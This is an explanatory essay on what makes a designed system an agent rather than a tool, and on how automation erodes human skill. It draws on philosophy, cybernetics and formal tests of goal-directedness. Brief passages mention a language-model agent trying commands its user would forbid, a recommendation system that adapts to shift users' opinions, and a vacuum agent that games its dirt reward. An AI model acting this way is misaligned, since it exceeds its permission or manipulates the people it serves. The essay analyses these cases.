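# When a designed system counts as an agent rather than a tool, and what automation does to human agency

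## Tools, agents and automation: the terms and the two questions

The distinction between a tool, which somebody uses, and an agent, which acts, goes back at least to Aristotle's *Politics* (about 350 BC). Its first book divides the instruments a household needs into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. Aristotle calls a slave a living possession and a servant an instrument that ranks above all the others. He then imagines instruments that do their own work, like the mythical tripods of Hephaestus, which entered the assembly of the gods by themselves. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre with no hand on them, he writes, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves".

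That remark raises two questions. The first is what separates the look-out from the rudder. Aristotle classed both as instruments because both serve the pilot's purposes, but the look-out also sees, judges and could refuse. A shuttle that wove by itself would fall somewhere between the two. The second question is what happens to the people around the shuttle. The weaver would no longer weave, and the master would give orders to a device. Aristotle thought the master needed to know only how to order the work that the slave knew how to do, so without the slave's knowledge there might be nobody left in the house who could tell good weaving from bad.

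Aristotle went on to defend slavery as natural for some people, against contemporaries who thought it rested on law alone. His defence fails, partly because the people he classed as instruments formed purposes of their own. Someone can be an agent and still serve as another's instrument, so the fact that a machine serves its owner does not show that it is only a tool.

A designed system is anything people build or train to do something, from a thermostat to a language model. It is a tool, or instrument, if the purposes of its user or maker explain its operation, and an agent if it acts in pursuit of goals, though philosophers and engineers disagree about what that requires. Automation means having a machine do work, including making decisions, that a person did before. Human agency is people's capacity to form their own purposes, act on them with skill and control the result. Automation can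 damage one part of that capacity and spare the rest. For example, a driver who follows a navigation program still chooses the destination freely but may forget how to find the way there.

### Two ideas of action

The standard philosophical account of action comes from work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, you come home and turn on the light, which alerts a burglar you didn't know was there. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event under two descriptions. You did only the first intentionally, but alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the event was intentional under one of its descriptions. If you had tripped over the rug and hit the switch with your elbow, the event would not have been intentional under any description, and it would have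 been something that happened to you.

According to New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)*, Anscombe held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the person's reason. If asked why you turned on the light, you might say that you wanted to see the room and believed the switch would light it. The answer pairs a goal with a belief about how to reach it. Davidson added that the desire and the belief must cause the movement, and must cause it in the right way. The second condition rules out cases like his climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement he had reason to make, but he has not acted. Philosophers have never agreed on what counts as "the right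 way", and the Encyclopedia treats this as the most persistent problem for the theory.

Engineers require much less of an agent. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce effects. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. It follows one rule, which is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

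Such a rule, which maps what a system receives to what it does, is called a policy. Russell and Norvig call it the agent function. It is a function *f*: *P\** → *A*, where *P\** is the set of all possible histories of sensor readings and *A* is the set of available actions. A full table of the function grows quickly as the histories get longer. The vacuum cleaner has four possible readings, so a table of every ten-reading history has 4¹⁰ rows, more than a million, although a single sentence states the rule that fills in every row.

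Russell and Norvig even call this machine rational, assuming it earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, clean squares stay clean, its sensors are accurate and the designer knows the layout in advance. Under those assumptions, no other policy has a higher expected score. If each move loses a point, the machine is no longer rational, because it keeps rolling back and forth between two clean squares. If it is rewarded instead for the amount of dirt it picks up, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean it up again. Whether the machine is rational therefore depends on the measure the designer picks.

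Anscombe's question, applied to the vacuum cleaner, is why it moved right. The sensor registered a clean square, and the program pairs that reading with moving. That is a cause of the movement, but it is hard to see it as the machine's reason, because nothing inside the machine represents a clean floor as an end or moving right as a means to it. The clean floor is a goal for the people who built or bought the machine. So the vacuum cleaner is an agent on Russell and Norvig's account and a tool on Davidson's, although the two accounts don't disagree about how it works.

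The negative verdict assumes that beliefs and desires are real inner states. Daniel Dennett, who would ascribe them wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, has no objection in principle to artificial agents. Davidson, by contrast, held that only creatures with language have the relevant attitudes. That condition excludes dogs and infants, and it seems less reliable for distinguishing people from machines now that software writes fluent prose.

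Both ideas handle borderline cases badly. Russell and Norvig admit that their definition would include a pocket calculator, which "chooses" to display 4 when given 2 + 2. They offer the notion of an agent as an aid to analysis and don't claim that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. Another textbook, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, lists worms, thermostats, airplanes and countries among agents, a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *19 posts tagged "agent-definitions"*. The standard account is too narrow if read as a theory of all agency, since a bacterium swimming towards food seems to be doing something even though it has no beliefs about food. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the narrow idea includes no artificial systems and the broad idea includes all of them, so neither distinguishes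 a diagnostic program from a humanoid robot. He proposes a scale with several kinds of agency.

A scale still needs criteria, and these are disputed even for the simplest agents. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) defined a minimal agent as a system that is distinct from its surroundings and actively regulates its exchanges with them according to its own norms. They thought bacteria qualify but artificial systems do not, because artificial systems do not keep themselves alive. Longin replies that AI systems trivially meet the condition about norms, since programmers give every one of them a goal. But the condition requires norms that the system itself generates, and a goal set by a programmer seems to be exactly what it was meant to exclude.

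### Language-model agents

The word "agent" now usually refers to a newer kind of system, the language-model agent. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to what it receives. On its own, it replies and stops. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, with software it can operate, to carry out a task over many steps.

Suppose a user asks a system built on a language model to find out why a website keeps crashing. The model first outputs a request to open the error log. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness, detects the request, opens the log and adds its contents to the text so far. The model receives this longer text and produces the next request, perhaps to change a line of code, then another to run a test. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is complete, or when the harness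 reaches a limit. The accumulated text serves as short-term memory. In Russell and Norvig's terms, this text is the history of readings, and the model and harness together carry out the policy.

Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". (Engineers use "tools" here for the functions a model can call, such as a web search or a file editor.) He considered adding that a user sets the goal but decided against it because in some products one model already sets goals for others. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a work on finding unauthorised agents on company computers, uses nearly the same test. The software must access a language model, run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and have tools that act on its surroundings, and a script of a few dozen lines can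 meet all three conditions.

Willison's optimism about agreement was premature. He had once gathered 211 definitions from readers, which a language model sorted into 13 groups, and the spread has not narrowed much since:

- *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools.
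- OpenAI, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents*, speaks of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's wording requires that the model direct its own process and use of tools.
- The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison also quotes, means something like an employee or an intern.
- Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 products, require at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, the power to change things on a computer, and some ability to handle vague requests and new tasks.

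The dispute over what counts as an agent predates language models. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) notes that an AI paper used the word in 1973, and that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that it might become a "noise term". Bent proposes that an agent must at least have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep a record of the state of things between interactions. The two-square vacuum cleaner fails the last two requirements because it responds only to the square it is in. In practice, the confusion first affects testing, since researchers publish results for quite different systems under one name.

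Even if every engineer adopted one definition of "agent", the philosophical question of whether the systems that meet it act for reasons would remain open. Engineers are mostly arguing about how much a system does before a person steps in. Staufer and colleagues state that they use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without implying human-like intention. Willison holds that AI agents, despite the name, cannot form their own goals as people can.

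### Three ways to lose a skill

The terms used to discuss the second question are no clearer. If a hospital installs a program to interpret electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, three different things may follow.

The job may need less skill, so that the hospital can now hire someone who can attach the electrodes but cannot read the trace. This is deskilling in the sense of Harry Braverman and the sociologists of work who followed him, and it can happen even if no individual worker loses any skill.

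A cardiologist who has read traces for twenty years may become slow and unsure at it after a program takes over the task. This is skill decay, which *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) defines as the loss of acquired skills through infrequent use or none. The job may still require the skill, for instance when the program breaks down. Skill decay is hard to measure by asking people about it, because they may not notice their own decline and tend to play it down if they do. The study therefore asked writers what they did to maintain their skills.

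A trainee who has never seen a trace without the program's interpretation printed beside it may never learn to read one. Physicians have begun to call this never-skilling. The trainee has lost no skill, so comparing her with her earlier self would show no harm. To detect the harm, a test has to compare her with people who trained without the program.

Medical writers often use "deskilling" for the cardiologist's case, which can cause confusion. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, define it as a reduction in the skill a task requires, and in the next sentence as the gradual erosion of a clinician's own reasoning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* is more careful, following the physicians Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol in separating three risks: losing an existing ability, failing to form one, and mis-skilling, which is learning bad habits from a machine's errors.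 These categories still omit the change in the job itself, which an employer controls most directly.

### Prediction, blame, law and control

Whether a system counts as an agent affects what people should expect from it. A pilot doesn't expect a jammed rudder to find another way to turn the ship, but the user of a language-model agent should expect it to try a second command when the first fails, and that command may be one the user would have forbidden.

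Whether a system is called a tool or an agent also affects whom people blame. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that even complex AI systems remain tools, because their purposes come from outside and their behaviour is deterministic apart from randomness that developers deliberately add. It argues that calling them agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy them. The worry about blame is reasonable, but the appeal to determinism is weak, because on Davidson's theory human actions also have causes, and having the right causes is what makes them actions. The paper's case that AI systems are tools therefore depends on its argument that their purposes come from outside.

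By contrast, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a system that plans, calls on other software and can hire people to run errands is an actor in society, no longer a mere tool, and that it confronts a legal system designed for human operators. One can accept that the law faces this difficulty without calling the system an actor, because a court may struggle to trace a harm back to a person whether or not the software in between had intentions.

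Who is in charge is a separate question, because a designer can decide much of it independently of what the system can do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) keep the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) the same and vary only the user's role. As an operator, the user plans the work and the system makes suggestions. As a collaborator, the user shares the work and can take over at any moment. As a consultant, the user comments on the system's plan and can pause it, but may be unable to take over. The next two roles are approver and observer.

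These roles determine what the design lets a person do. Effective control, the ability to understand and change what a machine does in time for it to matter, also depends on the person. A consultant who can no longer judge a plan, or never learned how, can still press the pause button but has no good way of knowing when to do so.

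## The prediction test: does it help to describe the system by its goals?

One way to tell whether a system is an agent or a tool is to watch what it does and ask whether knowing its goals would help predict its behavior. This test requires no view about what the system is made of or whether it is conscious. It grew out of work on machines that correct their own errors.

### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose scientifically respectable by defining it through behaviour alone. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about systems that act to reduce the gap between how things are and how they should be.

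The paper defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and purposeful if it is active and "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully by this definition. A clock doesn't, although people design it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun doesn't either, since it can just as well fire at random.

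Most of the purposeful behaviour considered in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" relies on negative feedback, in which the system corrects its course according to its remaining distance from the goal. A snake's strike at a frog is an exception, because it is too fast for the snake to correct by sight once it has begun.

The household thermostat is the standard simple example of feedback. A traditional model contains a strip of two bonded metals, which bends as the temperature changes because one metal expands more than the other. Suppose the dial is set to 65 degrees Fahrenheit (about 18 Celsius). When the room cools to 64, the strip touches a contact, closing a circuit that starts the furnace. As the room warms, the strip bends back, and at 66 the circuit opens and the furnace stops. The gap between 64 and 66 keeps the furnace from switching on and off every few seconds. Turning the dial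 moves the contact, so the strip meets it at a different temperature. On a cold night the furnace runs longer, but the room stays near 65.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that such definitions were far too broad. Even a still object "behaves", he noted, if the things around it are moving. The 1943 paper called the relation between a thing and its goal a "correlation" but did not define the term, so Taylor read it in its ordinary sense of a mutual relation. Almost everything that moves ends up in some such relation to something. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

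In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked him what difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors, rather than a driver, steered a car chasing a man down a road. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that machinery rules out purpose, but it doesn't address the breadth of their definition.

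This breadth proved hard to correct. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers a marble in a bowl, which resembles a goal-directed system because it returns to the bottom whichever way it is pushed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding conditions, but Bedau offers counterexamples to the possible readings of them. If the system must depend on at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature qualifies. If two independent forces must restore the system, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water, because they each respond only to the blood, not to each other. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition of this kind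 will work.

The 1943 definition can be partly defended on the grounds that the marble is passive, since its energy comes from whoever pushed it. But the same clause makes the thermostat passive, because the thermostat only controls energy that the furnace supplies. The thermostat and furnace together are active, so whether a system counts as active depends on where the observer draws its boundary.

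### Three stances towards a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) shifted the focus from the object to the person trying to predict it. In his example, someone playing chess against a computer could try to predict its moves in three ways.

- From the **physical stance**, she works from the machine's material state and the laws of nature. She might predict that it will do nothing because it isn't plugged in. In principle she could also trace the currents through the circuits until a move came out, but the labour would be hopeless.
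- From the **design stance**, she works from the program and assumes that it runs as designed, as a typist expects the bell to ring near the margin without knowing what the bell is made of.
- From the **intentional stance**, she assumes that the machine wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make the best move it can. She then works out what the best move is.

Dennett thought the choice between the three stances was purely practical. The same person can take the intentional stance toward a system when competing against it, the design stance when programming it and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradicting herself.

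Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes Dennett's criterion that an object is an intentional system if one can successfully adopt the intentional stance towards it. Dennett later added that the predictions must be useful and abundant. He considers it misplaced to worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs, because the player makes the same calculation whether she speaks of its beliefs or of its store of information.

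The criterion also doesn't require any particular internal mechanism. Stich recalls Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's program closely models Mary's mental processes, while Sally's produces the same actions by a quite different method. All three are equivalent from the intentional stance, so on this test they are all agents if any of them is. People who think, as Davidson did, that agency depends on the right inner causes will see this as a reason to reject the test.

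The stance also assumes that the system is rational, and this assumption is its weakest part. Dennett admits that the player's prediction fails if the program has a flaw, or if she isn't good enough to find the best move. No human is good enough against a modern chess program. Anyone can predict that the program will win, but almost nobody can say how, so knowing its goal helps predict the result much more than the moves. Predicting a machine's mistakes usually requires knowing something about its design, for instance that it looks only four moves ahead. Stich would keep the notion of an intentional system but drop what he calls its "infatuation with idealized rationality".

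The opposite problem is that the stance can succeed too easily. We can correctly predict that a dropped stone will fall by saying that it wants to reach the ground. We can also predict when a thermostat will close its switch by saying that it wants the room to be at 65 degrees, and Dennett was willing to speak of thermostats this way. The test can distinguish agents from other systems only if the goal has to add something to the prediction.

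### The unity condition

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that talk of goals is legitimate only where it unifies episodes of behaviour that otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition. Chemistry could in principle explain each movement of an animal more deeply and precisely than talk of wants does, but he argues that wants are still worth mentioning because they group together behaviour that a mechanical account would leave unconnected.

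If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, a single rule linking stimulus to movement covers the facts, and saying that it wants food adds nothing. A fox, by contrast, stalks, digs, waits or raids a bin in response to very different sights and smells. These situations share only the fact that the fox can do something in them to get food, and its movements share only their tendency to get it. An observer who knows the goal can predict that the fox will go after that rabbit "somehow", in Bennett's phrase, which no list of reflexes would supply. Describing the fox by its goal also allows for error, because a situation need only resemble, to the animal's senses, one in which it can get food.

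We can use the same reasoning to decide which goal to ascribe. Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call and its companions climb a tree. The monkey may have wanted them to climb, or it may have wanted them to believe that a leopard was near. If it calls on many occasions, and its companions could respond differently to news of a leopard each time, then only the goal of making them believe a leopard is near explains all the calls.

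The thermostat closes the circuit whenever the strip cools past a certain point. It fails the condition because that rule already covers everything it does. Bennett treats unity as a matter of degree but adds that some things don't qualify at all. The condition doesn't exclude artefacts as such, since it concerns only how complex the behaviour is and in what way. A house controller that could run the furnace, lower the blinds or order more fuel, depending on what had gone wrong, would start to meet it.

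A language-model agent repairing a website meets the test more easily. It may read a log, change a line of code or restart a server, and each of these steps tends to get the site working. That goal distinguishes the repairs from other things the model does, such as writing a poem. A mechanical account, in which the model produces the next piece of text from the text so far, covers all the repairs but applies equally well to the poem.

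### Agents and devices

Bennett's condition leaves the comparison between the two accounts to judgement. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned it into a calculation. Their observer sees only a system's inputs and outputs and compares two ways of describing them. A device description states directly which output follows which input. An agent description states a goal and derives the outputs by working out what would best achieve it. If the observer starts with even odds between the two, Bayes' rule gives

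P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the goals the observer considers, and M_d is their probability averaged over all the input-output rules.

Describing a system as an agent tends to work better when a short goal replaces a long list of rules. A falling stone is a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path unexplained. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contains a network that can pick a strong move from the current position without looking ahead. The network only reacts, as a thermostat does, but a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat itself as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold"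 and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Under Bennett's stricter condition, a tie is not enough to justify mentioning the goal.

The experiments use a triangle that can move up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Suppose it takes ten steps straight across open floor towards the red balloon, and at each step exactly one move is best for getting there.

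Under the agent description, the triangle makes the best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε and averages over every value from 0 to 1. The probability of ten best moves in a row is the integral of (1 − ε)¹⁰, which is 1/11. Each balloon has a prior weight of 1/4, so red contributes 1/44. The other three can only add to this, so M_g is at least 1/44.

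For the device description, the move depends on a context, which consists of what is in the cell ahead and what the last move was. All ten steps have the same context here, with empty floor ahead and a last move in the same direction. The observer doesn't know how likely each of the four moves is in that context and again averages over all the possibilities, which gives

M_d = (3! × 10!) / 13! = 6/1716 = 1/286

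The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore at least (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) = 13/15, or about 0.87.

The agent description has the advantage because it needs less data to predict the moves well. The device description gives the ten moves probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on, because it starts with no information about which of four moves belongs to the context. Given the right balloon, the agent description gives them 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, because the map already settles which move is best and only the error rate is unknown. Having to choose among four balloons divides the agent description's overall probability by four, but its better predictions make up for this by the third move.

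Now suppose the triangle walks straight ahead until it meets a wall and then turns. Each context always produces the same move, so the device description soon predicts every step. But whichever balloon is taken as the goal, many of the moves lead the wrong way and count as errors under the agent description. The table gives the results for this path and five others. Each score is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better, and a score lower by 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable.

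| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changed target partway | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path to the magenta balloon is nearly a thousand times as probable under the agent description. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it still favours the agent description by a factor of almost 100,000. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to lead there.

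The last two rows need more caution. The path with a change of target counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals, with a penalty in probability for each switch. With a single fixed goal, its score is 92.14, much worse than the device's. Allowing switches seems fair, since people change their minds too, but an observer who allowed them without a penalty could fit a goal to any path. The random walk comes out as a device with probability 0.92, although neither description fits it well, because the formula has no third option. Orseau and colleagues left open how well these results match human judgements about what is an agent.

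### What the observer brings

A rock rolls into a drainpipe and happens to block it completely. Suppose an observer considers four possible goals for the rock, including blocking the pipe, and four possible movements, including staying put. The rock stays put for ten moments. The context never changes, and each time staying put is the single best move for blocking the pipe. The calculation is then the same as for the red balloon, and it gives a probability of at least 0.87 that the rock is an agent.

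Hardly anyone would accept that. Bennett's condition excludes the rock because there is only one situation and one response to unify. The formula gives the wrong result because the observer knows too little about rocks. Someone who gave reasonable weight to the rule "wedged things stay where they are" would get a much lower number.

The balloon result is just as sensitive. If the observer's only device rule is "keep going the same way", and its unknown error rate is treated as before, M_d rises from 1/286 to 1/11. The probability of an agent then drops from 0.87 to about 0.2 if the ten steps lead towards no other balloon, although the triangle's movements are the same.

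Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence. They call the probability subjective and, in their subtitle, offer only "a relative definition of agency". They also consider an ideal observer with unlimited computation, who halves a description's weight for every extra bit of length. But such an observer can redescribe any agent as a device by writing a program that contains a planner and the goal. The planner adds a fixed length to the description, so the evidence for "agent" can never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watches.

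Penalising slow programs as well as long ones would count heavily against that trick. But this scheme doesn't penalise agent descriptions for the computation used in planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. That may be sensible engineering, but in close cases the size of the penalty would determine which things count as agents.

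### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They imagine a theorist who knows exactly what a system would do in response to every possible sequence of inputs, and who asks whether this behaviour is the best possible for some goal, in some environment that the theorist could take the system to believe it is in. The answer is yes for every system, and for every deterministic system there is some goal and environment for which its behaviour is the *only* best one.

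The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) constructs a suitable environment for any deterministic system. The goal is to succeed at least once. At each step, the environment grants success with probability 3/4, as long as all behaviour so far matches what the given system would do. After a single departure, success becomes permanently impossible. The given system is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. Any system that behaves differently has some chance of departing from the pattern before its first success, and so of never succeeding. Even a lamp timer is therefore perfectly rational in an environment where success depends on switching the lamp on at six and off at ten.

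McGregor and colleagues describe this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and direct it at Orseau and colleagues' approach. If every deterministic behaviour is optimal for something, an observer cannot identify an agent by whether its behaviour is optimal for some goal. The companion paper questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

The theorem rules out any test that requires only that *some* goal fit, but it is less of a problem for a test that compares descriptions. The timer's supposed goal repeats its program line by line. It is no shorter than the program and adds no predictions, so an observer who penalises long goals will not prefer it. The triangle's observer also fixed the four balloons and the map in advance, while McGregor and colleagues let the goal and the believed environment vary without limit. They acknowledge that their framework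 cannot rank one ascription above another, and so omits Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that limits on memory and computation explain this difference.

That seems right, but it makes the verdict depend on the observer. The length of a goal's description depends on the language she writes it in, and the goals she considers depend on what she already knows. A chess player with ordinary human abilities has good reason to treat the computer as wanting to win and the rock as wanting nothing. But she cannot infer that every possible observer would have to draw the line between agents and devices in the same place.

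Watching a system can also establish only so much, because a goal may fit everything the system has done so far and still give the wrong prediction once conditions change. The triangle's ten steps fit both heading for the red balloon and simply walking in a straight line. Moving the balloon and seeing whether the triangle turns would help tell which it is doing. The rock will stay in its pipe even if someone diverts the water into another one. Such experiments belong to a causal test of agency, in which the experimenter changes what the system's actions would achieve and checks whether it then acts differently.

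## The adaptation test: would the system act differently if its actions had other effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a drainpipe fails this test, because it would not shift to fill the gap if someone replaced the pipe with a wider one.

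A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A shopkeeper who had copied the same price from an old catalogue would keep charging it. Someone who only recorded prices could not tell the firm from the shopkeeper, because they differ only in what they would do under other conditions.

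The definition also works for systems with very little behaviour to observe, because even a system that only sets one switch can set it differently if the switch has other effects. Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device descriptions is almost no use when a system makes a single choice between two options, because any description of that choice is already short.

### Causal graphs and the mouse

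A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables depend on which. An arrow runs from one variable to another if intervening from outside to change the first, with everything else held fixed, changes the second. For example, an arrow runs from rain to wet pavement because changing whether it rains changes whether the pavement is wet. No arrow runs from a barometer to a storm, because forcing the needle down doesn't bring a storm, even though falling readings and storms occur together.

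In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. It chooses a direction (D), ends up on a square (X) and either gets some cheese or doesn't (U), so the graph is D → X → U. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

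A mouse that chooses right reaches the right-hand square and finds the cheese there with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. It slips left and finds the cheese there with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Choosing right therefore succeeds 70% of the time and, by the same calculation, choosing left succeeds 30% of the time.

The graph would look the same for a clockwork mouse that always went right. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues give every variable an extra node, its mechanism, which represents the rule that sets the variable's value. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, p, the mechanism of U is the usual place of the cheese, q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Arrows can also run between mechanisms, and an arrow from q to the policy means moving the cheese changes how the mouse chooses.

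| Chance of moving as chosen (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

The mouse should reverse its rule if the cheese moves to the other side, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it didn't choose. If both happen, it should keep its original rule. The clockwork mouse goes right regardless of these changes.

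The mouse must be able to learn about the change. The experimenter can change where the cheese usually is and run many trials until the mouse's behaviour settles. Secretly moving the cheese in a single trial would prove nothing, because the mouse could not have known about it.

### Finding the decision and the goal by experiment

Now suppose the experimenter doesn't know which variable is a decision and which is a goal. The procedure is as follows.

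1. Hold all the nodes fixed except two, vary one of the pair, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat for every pair in both directions. For the mouse, this gives arrows from p and from q to the policy.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, test whether the system cares about the variable for its own sake, by cutting that variable off from everything it affects. If the mouse gets cheese at random wherever it lands, it no longer has any reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the graph, so the mouse's response to q passes this check.
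3. Test whether the system is adjusting for the sake of a result, by cutting the suspected decision off from its effects. If the mouse lands on a random square whatever it chooses, its response to q should disappear. A response that continued would be an ordinary physical dependence.
4. An arrow that passes both checks runs from a goal to a decision. Here it runs from the cheese to the choice of direction. Decisions and goals that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

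Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the true decisions and goals, given several assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change. The procedure will therefore not recognize a mouse as an agent if it learns slowly or never notices that the cheese has moved. The procedure also merges agents that share a goal, so it counts a person and a robot that both act to satisfy the person's preferences as one agent.

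The adaptation test can reveal influence that an ordinary diagram doesn't show. Designers who worry that a recommendation system will push people towards extreme views might reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. The system would then seem to gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. But if the designers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the system's policy, so the system still adapts to its own effect on people.

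In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that this test gives only a yes or no answer and requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand. Their alternative measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal. A mouse that can see the cheese and walks towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This measure is a graded form of the prediction test, and it does not test what the mouse would do if the world worked differently.

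In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system able to adapt and choose well under a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They reconstruct the model's causal graph and probabilities from the exact conditions at which the best choice changes. If the system's choices are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally could work by different methods, but if both adapted well enough, the same causal model could be recovered from either. The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't alter the environment, such as labelling a picture, so it doesn't apply to the mouse.

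### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat does different things in a warm room and a cold one, but always by the same rule. Suppose someone swaps the furnace for a cooling unit. Closing the circuit now makes a cold room colder, but the thermostat still closes it, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Its designers would have wired it the other way if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

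They reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to get more. Developers usually freeze the policy after training, so if the effects of its actions later change, the policy generally stays the same and the system fails the test. The training process passes, because training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy.

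Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This explains why a thermostat seems to be *for* something. But the test becomes too easy to pass when it includes a system's maker. A toolmaker who learned that nails had become softer would make a different hammer, so a hammer considered together with its maker passes too. The wider test therefore cannot distinguish a thermostat from a hammer, and it leaves open whether the goals belong to anyone but the makers.

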